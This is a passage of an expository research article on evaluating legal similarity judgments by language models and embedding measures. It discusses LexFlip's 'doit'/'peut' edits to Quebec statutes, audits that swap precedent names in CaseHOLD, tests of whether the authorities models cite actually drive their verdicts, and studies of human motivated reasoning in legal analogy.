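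The best reply is that every test of legal similarity needs some standard, and a factor list makes that standard visible. Zhang and Ashley describe the factors as explicit and auditable. A critic can reject the threshold for F10, for example, or the link between a safe and efforts at secrecy, then recompute the key and see which predictions change. Nobody can do that with the lending triplets, because the lawyers' reasons are missing. Researchers can also compute the key under several versions of the list and keep only the items whose answer is the same under all of them. For Harlow's case, any version that includes F1, F4 and F6 and orders precedents by shared factors will favour Q once the agreement is removed.

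A factor list is therefore better for testing whether a model follows a stated standard than whether it has found the right one. If a model departs from the answer key and gives a reason, a lawyer should read the reason before counting the answer as a mistake. Trade-secret law has an unusually well-developed factor list, though one of the 2026 audits also edits factors in tort cases. In most other fields, someone would have to write the list first.

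## One-word edits to Quebec statutes

Few fields of law have a factor list, but a legislature sometimes defines the legal effect of a single word. Article 51 of Quebec's *Loi d'interprétation* (Éditeur officiel du Québec), the statute on how to read the province's other statutes, does this for "doit" (must) and "peut" (may). "Doit" imposes an absolute duty, and "peut" makes the act optional. Swapping the two verbs therefore changes what a law requires while leaving nearly all of its text the same.

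Baral built LexFlip, released in September 2026, from 373 small edits to French sentences in Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act and Highway Safety Code. Developers use automatic scores to check whether a plain-language version of a legal text keeps its meaning. LexFlip tests whether those scores fall when the legal meaning changes, but it doesn't test an AI system's similarity choices.

The first statute is Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Loi sur l'assurance automobile*. Article 12.1 begins "La Société doit être mise en cause" and requires litigants to bring the public insurer into any lawsuit about whether a car caused an injury. Changing "doit" ("must") to "peut" ("may") would let them leave the insurer out.

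The original and edited sentences have an average word overlap of 0.93. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both sentences, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, replacing one word in a sentence of 28 distinct words gives 27/29, or 0.93. A grammar check removes edits that produce bad French.

### The margin fraction

Let $s$ be the original sentence, $s'$ the edited one and $u$ an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. If $m$ is the score that a system gives to a pair, then the margin fraction is

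$$\frac{m(s,s)-m(s,s')}{m(s,s)-m(s,u)}.$$

The measure is 0 if the system scores the edited sentence like a perfect copy and 1 if it scores the sentence like an unrelated one. Dividing by the range makes different systems comparable, because some embedding models give even unrelated sentences a fairly high score.

One of the systems is a prompted judge, a DeepSeek chatbot that rates how well one sentence preserves the legal meaning of another. After rescaling, its average is 1.000 for identical pairs, 0.632 for edited pairs and 0.006 for unrelated pairs, so its margin is

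$$\frac{1.000-0.632}{1.000-0.006}=0.370.$$

| System | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Prompted judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE (embedding) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

The last two rows show the extremes among seven similarity measures. Four compare sentence embeddings, and three are versions of BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of individual words. All seven scores barely change when an edit reverses the law.

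An entailment model estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The two-way version checks both directions and keeps the lower score. It needs both because "must" implies "may" but not the reverse. Checking only one direction gives a margin of 0.424 or 0.473, depending on the direction. The model gives a sentence paired with itself less than the maximum score, so the usual requirement that identical pairs get the maximum would have excluded the system with the highest margin in the table.

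A margin near 1 is a sensible goal for a system that checks rewrites, but not obviously for one that finds similar texts. A rule that permits something is still closer to a rule that requires it than to an unrelated rule about headlights. Nobody has established the right margin for a similarity score, so a low margin is not necessarily a mistake.

### Which edits the systems notice

Baral also reports the average margin by type of edit, across all 13 systems tested. These are most of the types:

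| Edit | Sentences | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: drop "ne ... pas" (not) | 21 | 0.333 |
| Time: swap "before" and "after" | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount: multiply by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| Duty to permission: "doit" to "peut" | 82 | 0.241 |
| Permission to duty: "peut" to "doit" | 111 | 0.167 |
| Scope: "all the" to "certain" | 42 | 0.153 |
| Connective: swap "and" and "or" | 53 | 0.069 |
| Party: swap "insurer" and "insured" | 14 | 0.035 |

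The margin for swapping the parties is surprisingly low, since the edit can make the customer owe what the company owed. There are only 14 sentences with this edit, though, and only nine with edits to time. The table's averages mainly reflect the three entailment scores and the judge, which account for about 87% of the total margin, so they provide little information about embeddings.

In about 14% of the 373 pairs, the judge scored the edited sentence no lower than the identical one. The seven similarity measures always scored the edited sentence lower, but only slightly.

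### Does the judge measure severity?

The judge gave the edited sentence an average of 4.72 out of 10 when "doit" ("must") became "peut" ("may"), and 8.02 when "peut" became "doit". Baral concludes that the judge tracks how severe a legal change is, not whether two sentences are legally equivalent. A judge of equivalence should score both directions alike, since "must" and "may" differ whichever came first.

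The two averages are hard to compare because they come from different sentences. Each source sentence received only one edit, so 82 sentences lost a duty and 111 others gained one. The published margins allow a rough check on whether this matters. The judge's margins work out to about 0.59 for removing a duty and 0.22 for adding one, while the other 12 systems average roughly 0.21 and 0.16.

As a group, those 12 should score a pair about the same in either order. Cosine similarity is symmetric, for example, and the entailment scores cover both directions. So the difference between 0.21 and 0.16 comes mainly from the sentences. It looks small only because most of the 12 hardly change. If nearly all of it comes from the three entailment scores, each of those scores differs by close to 0.2 between the two groups, which is more than half of the judge's difference of 0.37. The choice of sentences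 may therefore explain a good part of the asymmetry.

Some "peut" sentences may also keep their meaning after the edit. Article 116 of the Automobile Insurance Act, as quoted in the Groupement des assureurs automobiles' claims settlement agreement, *Convention d'indemnisation directe*, uses "ne peut" to limit a car owner to claiming against a particular insurer. With "ne doit", the limit remains, so a high score would be correct. Baral doesn't say whether LexFlip includes such sentences.

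They probably don't explain the whole result. If the judge gave them 10 and every other sentence in the group 4.72, about 69 of the group's 111 sentences would have to be of this kind. But only about 51 edited sentences in the entire dataset scored as high as their identical pairs.

Severity also depends on whose interests count. Under article 11, the public insurer "peut" (may) accept a late claim from someone with a serious reason for the delay. Changing "peut" to "doit" (must) gives accident victims a right and takes away the insurer's discretion. That seems at least as severe as making it optional to bring the insurer into a lawsuit.

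A better test would show the judge all 193 pairs again with the original and edited sentences swapped. The direction of the edit would matter if the low scores still went to pairs that lose a duty, but not if they stayed with the same sentences. Showing that severity is the reason would also require lawyers to rate the severity of each change, and the judge's scores would have to follow their ratings.

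### How the instructions change the result

The judge's instructions reconstruct a scale from *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), in which five law students rated simplified insurance clauses. The students first chose a band: 7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, or 1 for completely off track. They then started at the top of that band and subtracted a point for each error, such as an omission or an invented fact.

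On this scale, a clause with one wrong verb gets 9 if the rater considers it broadly accurate and 5 if imprecise. The average of 8.02 falls in the upper band and the average of 4.72 in the lower one. If the judge used the bands, a slight difference in its initial assessment could change the score by four points and exaggerate the asymmetry. The bands probably didn't cause the asymmetry, because Baral found it with every version of the instructions.

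The wording of the instructions affected the overall margin much more than repeating a run, which changed it by only 0.002. With instructions close to the students' scale, the margin was 0.421, and Baral does not explain why this differs from the main result of 0.370. A bare instruction without the list of error types raised it to 0.687, slightly above the margin for two-way entailment. Baral argues that a scale that subtracts a point per error can't penalise a reversed clause much, because the clause contains only one error. But the bare instruction may have made the judge score any change more harshly. LexFlip can't distinguish these explanations because it has no paraphrase control.

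The students' ratings cannot be used to identify which systems detect legal changes. Baral compared the systems with the students' ratings of 297 clauses. The difference in length between a clause and its simplified version correlated at 0.64 with the students' average rating, more strongly than any embedding or entailment score, even though the length measure has a LexFlip margin of only 0.011. Students took off points for omissions, which make a text shorter.

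### When an edit changes a ranking

Suppose a search system ranks candidate B above candidate C because it scores B as more similar to the anchor A. The gap is

$$g=s(A,B)-s(A,C)>0.$$

If an edit to the anchor moves the score difference toward C by $\Delta$, the gap becomes $g-\Delta$, so C overtakes B only if $\Delta>g$. An edit that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the order, however large the drop. If the researcher edits candidate B instead, only B's score changes, and it has to fall by more than $g$ for C to overtake B.

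Suppose a lawyer searches for a clause that imposes a duty, and the collection contains a faithful plain-language rewrite and a near-copy that turns the duty into a permission. Based on the LexFlip averages, LaBSE would score the near-copy at 0.972. If the rewrite scored 0.90 (an invented figure), the near-copy would rank first. An exact copy would score 1.000, so the edit lowers the score by 0.028, but it would have to lower it by more than 0.10 for the rewrite to rank first.

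Even a slight reaction to a change in meaning can decide which text a model ranks first when the candidates otherwise score almost the same. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (Michail, Clematide and Sennrich, 2025) gave five embedding models a German or French news sentence, its translation, and four sentences that resembled the translation but meant something else. The models ranked the true translation first in 82% to 95% of cases. LaBSE did best, averaging 94%, although its margin on LexFlip was only 0.039. The comparison with LexFlip is loose because the wrong answers had an average word overlap of only 0.47 with the right one, which made them easier to tell apart than LexFlip's pairs.

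Some of the wrong answers differed by a single word. Among these, Michail and colleagues found for every model that replacing a proper noun lowered similarity more than replacing any other kind of word. A legal search tool built on these embeddings might therefore be more sensitive to a change in a party's name than to a change in the party's duties.

For some triplets, no flip is possible. If $a$, $a'$, $b$ and $c$ are the embeddings of the original anchor, the edited anchor and the two candidates, each scaled to length 1, then

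$$\Delta=(a'-a)\cdot(c-b)\le\lVert a'-a\rVert\,\lVert c-b\rVert.$$

Suppose the two versions of the anchor have a cosine of 0.98 and the candidates have a cosine of 0.80 with each other. The distances are then 0.20 and 0.63, so $\Delta$ can't exceed about 0.13. If B leads by more than that, the order will stay the same however the edit changes the law. A researcher who counts flips should leave such triplets out.

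Training an embedding model to tell near-copies apart can make it worse at search. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, trained four models on extra examples in which a negation or a swap of roles changed the meaning. A standard measure of search quality fell by 8% to 9% in three models and by 40% in the fourth. The models got better at recognising negations, but their improvement on swapped roles was less clear. Training time was fixed, so some of the drop in search quality may have come from seeing fewer ordinary examples.

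Ralev and colleagues recommend finding candidates with embeddings and then checking them with a second model that compares the texts word by word. In their tests, a small neural network trained for this check could reject near-copies. A common reranking method improved search results but still scored near-copies as almost identical.

### From statutes to cases

LexFlip's edits change a rule, while the battery and lending edits change only the facts. A case description is also much longer than a statutory sentence, so one changed word would probably move its embedding even less. Researchers could measure this by computing the margin for case descriptions, with an unrelated case as $u$.

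Two-way entailment's success does not carry over easily to comparing cases either. Two different cases rarely entail each other, even when they are legally alike, and changing the trainer's name from Mark Olsen to Paul Grant breaks the entailment just as changing his intention does. Baral also warns that entailment models train on contrasts much like LexFlip's, such as negation and "all" against "some". Their margin may come from training on those patterns rather than from detecting their legal consequences.

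No lawyers checked LexFlip's labels. Baral treats each edit as a legal change by definition and suggests a small expert study as an improvement. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), another dataset of edited legal texts, had experts check the legal relevance of its edits. For "doit" and "peut", article 51 supports Baral's approach, but article 1 of the same statute allows context to override article 51. Under article 9 of the Automobile Insurance Act, a certain lawsuit "doit" be brought within 180 days. Many lawyers would still read those 180 days as a deadline if the word were "peut".

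## Changed case names and tort facts in two 2026 audits

Lawyers support an argument by citing an authority, such as a statute or an earlier case. A language model can do the same, but the citation does not prove that the authority influenced its answer. In October 2026, Sadhu and colleagues tested for this influence by changing the authority and checking whether the answer changed. In one of their four tests, they changed only the name of a case.

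### Replacing the name of a precedent

The test uses CaseHOLD, a dataset of more than 53,000 holdings from American court decisions. A holding is the legal rule on which a court decides a case. Each question contains an excerpt from a judgment that cites a precedent, with the precedent's holding left blank. The model picks the missing holding from five options.

Sadhu and colleagues gave each model thirty excerpts and prompted it to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with the number of one of five holdings. They then replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe", left the rest of the excerpt and the options unchanged, and asked again. American courts use Doe and Roe for parties who stay anonymous, so the placeholder looks like a case name but doesn't point to a particular precedent.

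The software found a precedent's name in only 24 of the 30 excerpts, and some models gave usable answers to both versions of fewer than 24. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Usable excerpts | Holding changed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0–0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18 | 1 | 5.6% | 0.0–16.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 | 2 | 8.3% | 0.0–20.8% |
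| Legal-Δ-14B | 24 | 2 | 8.3% | 0.0–20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 4 | 16.7% | 4.2–33.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23 | 5 | 21.7% | 8.7–39.1% |

All six are small models with public weights, and they are much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026. Legal-Δ-14B was trained for legal reasoning, and Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from partial files.

With so few excerpts, the rates are very uncertain. The interval for Qwen3-8B has no width only because a bootstrap that redraws from 18 unchanged answers always gets 18 unchanged answers. A model that changed its answer 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of changing none of 18. If Qwen3-8B had changed its answer on all six missing excerpts, its rate would be 25%. Two equally sensitive models would differ by at least as much as the two extremes, 0 of 18 and 5 of 23, about 6% of the time, according to a simple test that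 ignores the excerpts they share.

Sadhu and colleagues also ran no paraphrase control on CaseHOLD, only on their human-rights questions. Of the five models tested on both tasks, four changed a smaller share of answers when the case name changed in CaseHOLD than when the human-rights questions were paraphrased. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but there is no sign that these models react more to the case name than to any other small change in wording.

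### Weak dependence or an immaterial name?

The audit's abstract lists the CaseHOLD rates as evidence that a model's answer often doesn't depend on the authority it names. In the paper's more careful discussion, Sadhu and colleagues say the rest of the excerpt may be enough to identify the right holding, which would make the name redundant. They add that this test alone can't show whether the model ignored the name or didn't need it.

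Redundancy is a good explanation, because a judge wrote each excerpt to introduce the missing holding, and the surrounding sentences usually indicate what it was. The models chose correctly 73% to 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The correct option is the same under either case name, so a model that switches away from the right answer has made a mistake. The ideal rate of changed answers for this edit is close to zero.

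*AFL-Law*, a test built on 100 Indian Supreme Court cases, requires this kind of stability. It checks whether verdicts stay the same when researchers add authority cues without legal substance, use persuasive framing or translate the case. By that standard, Qwen3-8B's zero is the best result in the table.

However, the name of a precedent is less clearly immaterial than the trainer's name in the battery case, because a reader who knows the precedent can recall the holding from its name. If the precedent was in a model's training data, the model could likewise get the answer from the name alone.

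To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change the facts as well as the name. Here is an invented excerpt that cites *Garratt v. Dailey*, the case of the boy and the chair:

> A boy pulled a chair away as his aunt was sitting down. He did not want to hurt her, but he knew that she would fall. In *Garratt v. Dailey*, the court held that ____.

Suppose one option says that knowing a contact is substantially certain counts as intent for battery ("knowledge" in the table below), and another says that a careless contact is not battery ("careless"). The researcher then rewrites the facts to read, "A boy ran past a chair as his aunt was sitting down and knocked it over. He had not seen her." The case name and the facts can each be original or changed, which gives four versions.

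| What the choice depends on | *Garratt*, old facts | Doe v. Roe, old facts | *Garratt*, new facts | Doe v. Roe, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts in the excerpt | knowledge | knowledge | careless | careless |
| The name only | knowledge | a guess | knowledge | a guess |
| The name if familiar, otherwise the facts | knowledge | knowledge | knowledge | careless |
| Neither | knowledge | knowledge | knowledge | knowledge |

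The audit ran only the two versions with the old facts. On those versions, a model that compares facts and a model that uses neither the facts nor the name give the same answers. A model that follows a familiar name whenever one appears also gives those answers, because the name and the facts point to the same holding. The audit would record no dependence on the name for that last model, although the name decides its answer when the two conflict.

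If the excerpt keeps the name *Garratt* but changes the facts, the right answer is debatable, because the new facts don't change what the court in *Garratt* actually held. The answer key should therefore be based on the "Doe v. Roe" versions, where a model that relies on the facts has to change its answer. The new facts should also be worked into the story, as *PROSE* requires for criminal charges, because a sentence added at the end to say that the boy was careless would be too easy to spot.

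Researchers can also shorten the excerpt until the facts no longer point to only one holding. If replacing the name then changes the answer, the name was redundant in the full excerpt. If it still makes no difference, the model either ignores the name or has never learned what the precedent held. Researchers can find out which by asking the model what the court held in *Garratt*.

### How often models name the authority

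Sadhu and colleagues contrast the change rates with how often models named the correct authority, which ranged from 66.7% to 100% in their three tests other than CaseHOLD. They published no naming rate for CaseHOLD, so readers can't tell how often a model named a precedent there and then chose the same holding without it.

In the other tests, the model reads a document and answers yes or no to a question about it:

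- whether the facts of a human-rights case show a violation of a particular article of the European Convention
- whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to a particular area, such as criminal procedure
- whether a nondisclosure agreement contains a particular obligation

The researchers then keep the document the same and ask about a different article, area or obligation. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. A model might find a violation of Article 8, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which prohibits torture.

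High naming rates are unsurprising in this set-up because the question already contains the article's name, the prompt requires the model to name its authority, and a simple text match counts as success. Most answers restate the question in their opening sentence, so a model will name Article 3 whether or not the case involves torture. The name is therefore almost no evidence that the article affected the verdict. The audit supports this conclusion well, but only for models told to name an authority.

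The change rates are harder to interpret because changing the article also changes the question, and both questions may have the same correct answer. The correct answer differs between the two obligations in only 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect model would change its verdict 40% of the time. The models changed theirs 43.3% to 50.0% of the time, which is slightly above the correct rate, though far below the near-universal naming rate.

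It is more useful to separate the contracts where the verdict should change from those where it should not. The audit reports figures for the first group, and subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for the second.

| Model | Changed when it should | Changed when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 12 | 6 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
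| Legal-Δ-14B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the models changed 64% of the verdicts that should have changed and 34% of those that should not have. The obligation therefore has some influence on their verdicts, though Llama-3.1-8B hardly distinguishes between the two groups.

For the human-rights and Supreme Court tests, the researchers drew extra samples in which the correct answer always changes, so a perfect model would change every verdict. The five models they tested changed 21.4% to 53.3% of the human-rights verdicts and 33.3% to 66.7% of the Supreme Court verdicts.

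Ordinary mistakes explain part of the shortfall. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability $a$ and its errors are independent. Its two verdicts then differ when it gets both questions right or both wrong, which happens with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2.$$

A model with 80% accuracy would be expected to change 68% of its verdicts. Qwen3-8B was right on 88.9% of the original human-rights questions, so it would be expected to change about 80%, but it changed only 48.1% in the extra sample. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure comes from different cases, but mistakes at that rate would not explain all the unchanged verdicts. The model may lean toward finding a violation whichever article the question mentions, or the extra cases may have been harder.

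Sadhu and colleagues also asked about a made-up legal authority. This changed 10.0% to 51.7% of the human-rights verdicts, and for both Qwen models it changed more verdicts than a real article did. A perfect model would change about half of its verdicts on this test, because half of the cases involved a violation of the original article and nobody can violate an article that doesn't exist. The high rates alone therefore don't show that the models change their answers at random.

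### When the model settles on a verdict

A model might reach its verdict first and add the authority afterwards. To test for this, the researchers derived a provisional verdict from the model's internal activations at the end of each sentence. They counted the verdict as settled from the earliest sentence after which it no longer changed. In every test where they checked, no verdict settled before the model first named the authority.

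They suggest that models name the authority out of habit and then decide mostly from the facts. But they acknowledge that the result may be an artefact of when they measured. They took their first measurement at the end of the first sentence, when the model had usually named the authority, so they could not detect an earlier commitment.

They also counted how often a model named the authority again after committing. On the Supreme Court opinions, Qwen3-14B did so in every answer but changed only 30.0% of its verdicts when the issue area changed. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model that was given only the human-rights and Supreme Court tests, named the area again in 10.0% of its answers and changed 76.7% of its verdicts. Each figure comes from thirty cases, but on this evidence a model that keeps mentioning an authority is not more likely to depend on it.

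### Testing a stated reason

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines two ways a model can misreport its reasons. In a false attribution, the model reports that information influenced its answer when it didn't. In an omission, it leaves out information that did. Both definitions apply to individual answers. If a model names the authority in every answer and changes half of its verdicts, the other half are not necessarily false attributions, because the authority may have influenced some of those answers without changing the verdict.

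*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) made the comparison for individual questions outside law. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B several documents and a yes-or-no question, and asked which document's removal would change its decision most. They then removed each document in turn and measured how much the probability of "yes" changed. The model identified the document with the largest effect for only 26% of 200 questions.

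Removing one item at a time can miss the effect of a fact that the case states more than once, and the CaseHOLD test has the same weakness. Suppose the battery anchor said twice that Reed refused to be touched. Deleting either sentence alone wouldn't change the model's choice, because the other still establishes the refusal. If the model correctly gave the refusal as its reason, the test would wrongly count a false attribution. Researchers have to remove or change every passage that supports a point before concluding that the point didn't matter.

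A similar method would work for the battery triplet. The model first chooses between the physiotherapist and the gym employee and lists the facts it gives as reasons. The researcher then edits every fact, listed or not, one at a time, and compares how far each edit moves the choice with how far a paraphrase moves it. If the model lists the refusal but the consent edit moves its choice no further than the paraphrase does, its explanation is doubtful. If changing the town moves the choice and the model never mentioned the town, the explanation left out a real influence.

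*Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a procedure for writing such edits. A model receives a list of the concepts in a question, with instructions to change the value of one and keep the others. It must then indicate whether the edited question contradicts itself.

FACET, a 2026 working paper by Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula, changes the facts of US tort cases and checks whether the factors a model reports change accordingly. According to Sadhu and colleagues, the model's reports changed accordingly for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones.

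### Selected holdings and reported factors are not similarity choices

Neither audit asked a model which of two cases is more like a third. The options in CaseHOLD are statements of law, and a model can pick the right one by checking which fits the excerpt, without comparing the facts of two cases. Listing factors doesn't require a comparison either. A model could update its list correctly after every edit and still choose the candidate whose wording is closest to the anchor's.

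The name replacement would be easy to adapt to a triplet, though. Suppose the anchor is about a man who cuts his mouth on glass in a sealed tin of soup and sues the manufacturer. One candidate describes the snail in the ginger beer under the case's real name, *Donoghue v Stevenson*. The other, under an invented name, is about a diner who sues a restaurant because a waiter spilled hot soup on him. The researcher swaps the two names and leaves the facts unchanged. A model that compares the facts will choose the ginger beer case under either name, while one that favors the famous case name will switch to the spilled soup case after the swap.

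Researchers should ask the model which facts are more similar, not which case a court should follow. The model can also identify from a famous name which court decided the case, and this can affect whether a later court has to follow the decision.

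## How people judge which cases are similar

The answer keys for the battery and trade-secret triplets come from legal rules. People don't always compare cases by those rules, and which precedent seems closest can depend on which side they want to win. Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, tested this in two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with both undergraduates and law students.

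In two experiments, participants read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination lawsuit and an earlier case described as a precedent, then judged whether the two cases were analogous. In both experiments, they were more likely to find the cases analogous if the earlier case's outcome supported the policy they favoured in the current dispute.

This is an example of motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes affect how they weigh evidence without their noticing. In *Law, Politics, and Perception*, Braman argues that people trained in law sincerely try to reach the legally correct answer, but that their preferences still influence them, though only as far as they can reasonably justify the answer they prefer.

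### Why moderately similar cases are most open to bias

Braman and Nelson predicted that preferences would matter most when two cases are moderately similar. Suppose a gym bars a member who wears a religious headscarf, because it has a rule against headwear. Here are three invented precedents:

- A swimming pool barred a visitor in a religious headscarf under the same kind of rule.
- An airline refused to hire a steward who wore a religious necklace.
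- A bank refused a builder a loan because he had missed payments.

Almost everyone would call the pool case similar and the bank case different, regardless of who won. The steward case also concerns religious dress, but it is about a job, so a reader can honestly stress either point. Someone who wants the gym member to win might find the steward case similar if the steward won and different if he lost. Braman and Nelson found evidence of this pattern in both of their experiments.

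The triplet whose battery anchor had unclear intent was useful because a small shift in a model's leaning could change its answer. But people's policy views are also most likely to affect their answers to close triplets like that one. Leaving out every close triplet would make the test less sensitive, so it is better to keep them and check for bias.

For the steward case, the researcher could ask all participants for their views on religious dress at work, then tell half that the steward won and half that he lost. If supporters of the gym member see more similarity when the steward won, and opponents see more when he lost, preferences are affecting the answers. The researcher can use the same edit to test a model. The edit only makes sense if the question is about the facts, though, because under CATO's rules the winner of a precedent helps determine which differences are significant.

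### Does legal training reduce the bias?

The law students in Braman and Nelson's second experiment saw the cases somewhat differently from the undergraduates, but their training did not appear to reduce the effect of their policy views.

Practising lawyers may be different. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan and colleagues gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges were as divided as the public on political questions such as climate change and marijuana. Yet their answers to the legal problems did not vary with their cultural values, and neither did the lawyers'. The students' answers varied with their values nearly as much as the public's did.

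Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience together protect against this bias. The students had some training too, so experience may matter more, or people who stay in the profession may have been less prone to the bias from the start. The problems involved interpreting statutes, so lawyers could still be biased when they compare cases.

Researchers often use law students as experts because they are cheaper. Students checked the edits in *PROSE* and rated the insurance clauses in *JUDGEBERT*. Relying on students is probably less of a problem for insurance clauses than for the headscarf case, where many students will have a view on who should win.

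### Where lawyers' sense of similarity comes from

Sceptics such as Richard Posner and Ronald Dworkin doubt that lawyers discover similarities between cases. Knives can be like guns or like teaspoons, and only a rule or policy can determine which likeness matters. On this view, the rule decides the case, and calling the decision an analogy can hide the fact that the judge has made new law.

In 1914, for example, California's highest court held the owner of a lift to the same high standard of care as a railway or other passenger carrier. A commentator explained that the two were analogous because passengers entrust their lives to the operator. A sceptic would say that this is a policy reason for demanding more care from lift owners, and that the similarity is only a consequence of it.

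Defenders of analogy can accept that some principle must connect the cases and still deny that lawyers consciously apply it. The similarities people notice depend on what they have learned. A specialist in tort law may immediately see that the workings of a car are as hidden from its buyer as the snail was in the opaque bottle. An American free-speech lawyer will see a similarity between a Nazi march and a civil-rights march of the 1960s, since officials tried to stop both because of the marchers' views. Most other people would find the comparison bizarre or offensive.

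According to this argument, lawyers have no general talent for analogy. One study found that law school had no significant effect on verbal reasoning, including analogies. Lawyers see legal similarities because they have learned legal categories, just as a musician hears that a note is sharp without thinking about acoustics.

This plausibly explains how lawyers can sincerely perceive a similarity, but that perception can still be biased. Braman and Nelson's participants presumably also thought they were just comparing the cases, yet the outcome affected how similar the cases seemed to them. The sceptics therefore seem to be partly right, mainly about cases that are neither very similar nor very different.

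If the skill depends on knowledge of a field, the experts in a test should come from that field. A specialist in American torts may be no better than a layperson at comparing Chinese loan cases. Specialists may also skip the comparison. Someone who knows the rule could classify each case in the battery triplet as battery or negligence and pick the one with the same label.

### Three standards for the same edit

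Researchers can compare a model's choices with those of lay people, those of experts, or legal doctrine, and the three may disagree about the same edit. One possible edit to the battery anchor changes the sentence about the grip to "Later he mistook her for a client who had asked for help, gripped her forearm and turned it hard."

Under the rule that an honest mistake does not negate intent, this is still a battery, and the choice should stay with the physiotherapist, candidate B. Lay people might see the mistake as an accident and move toward the careless gym employee, candidate C. Lawyers might disagree with each other, because some states require an intent to harm or offend, and a trainer who thinks he has permission may not have that intent. These are guesses, but a model that moved toward C could be wrong under the rule and still agree with lay people and some lawyers.

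The right standard depends on what the model is for. A search tool for lawyers should find the cases that lawyers in the field consider close. Doctrine is the better standard for testing whether a model follows a stated rule. Laypeople's answers are relevant evidence when a legal test depends on ordinary people's judgment, as tests of whether someone acted reasonably often do.

### Do models vary less than people?

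Recent studies have compared people and models on legal judgments other than similarity choices. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2026), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan edited the facts of short stories about rules. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing its customers. A well-behaved guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse.

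In their first experiment, 115 people and four models, each run 240 times, rated whether someone had broken each of four such rules. Both wording and purpose influenced the people and every model. The same held for new stories written after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't just repeating published answers. People gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories than in the old ones, which the researchers had not predicted, and all four models did the same.

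The models' average answers were similar to people's, but the models' answers varied less, even though Nunes and colleagues had set each model's temperature to match the spread of the human answers as closely as possible. The average standard deviation was 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus but not for Gemini Pro or Llama 3.2. All four models are now outdated.

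A small spread in ratings can make an edit look more powerful than it is. A 3-point change in the average rating is about 2.6 standard deviations for people but 5.2 for GPT-4o. Researchers who report only the standardised effect would conclude that GPT-4o is twice as sensitive to the edit, although both averages moved by the same amount.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested many more models. They asked 26 models and about 250 people what amount was reasonable for each of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered every question 20 times, without explaining its reasoning. Most models answered 24 hours to the landlord question, while people's answers varied widely.

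The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, but the models did not always vary less. Patel and colleagues list the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the middle answer, for 22 questions. It was smaller for the models on 13, larger on 5 and the same on 4. For the question of how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the deviation was 60 days for models and 8 for people. The models' middle answer was also far higher, at 90 days compared with 10 for people.

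People's answers also vary by demographic group. Across all the questions, the models' answers were somewhat closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other respondents. A model could therefore appear to match human judgment better or worse depending on whom the researchers recruited.

These studies compare different kinds of variation. The human variation comes from different people each answering once, while running one model 240 times is more like asking one person the same question 240 times. Patel and colleagues combine both kinds for the models by pooling 20 answers from each of 26 models. Still, 26 models from six companies would probably disagree more if they differed from one another as people do.

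### What a single majority answer hides

Judges given the same facts and law can still disagree. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 110 US Supreme Court cases with one majority opinion and one dissent each. They turned each dispute into a yes-or-no question that the justices in the majority and those in dissent answered differently.

Ten recent models read the facts and the question and gave their own answers. On average, their answers matched the majority's 91% of the time, ranging from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5, so they barely reflected the disagreement among the justices. The models may have memorized the outcomes, because the cases are well known and date from 2025 or earlier.

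Zheng and colleagues then gave the models a profile of a justice's legal philosophy, without the name, and asked how that justice would answer. The profile covered 14 questions, such as whether the justice leans toward natural law (the view that law depends partly on morality) or legal positivism, which denies this. With the profile, the models correctly predicted 41% of the dissents, up from 9%, but their accuracy on majority opinions fell from 91% to 83%. The models can apparently represent the minority view to some extent if the prompt describes the judge who holds it.

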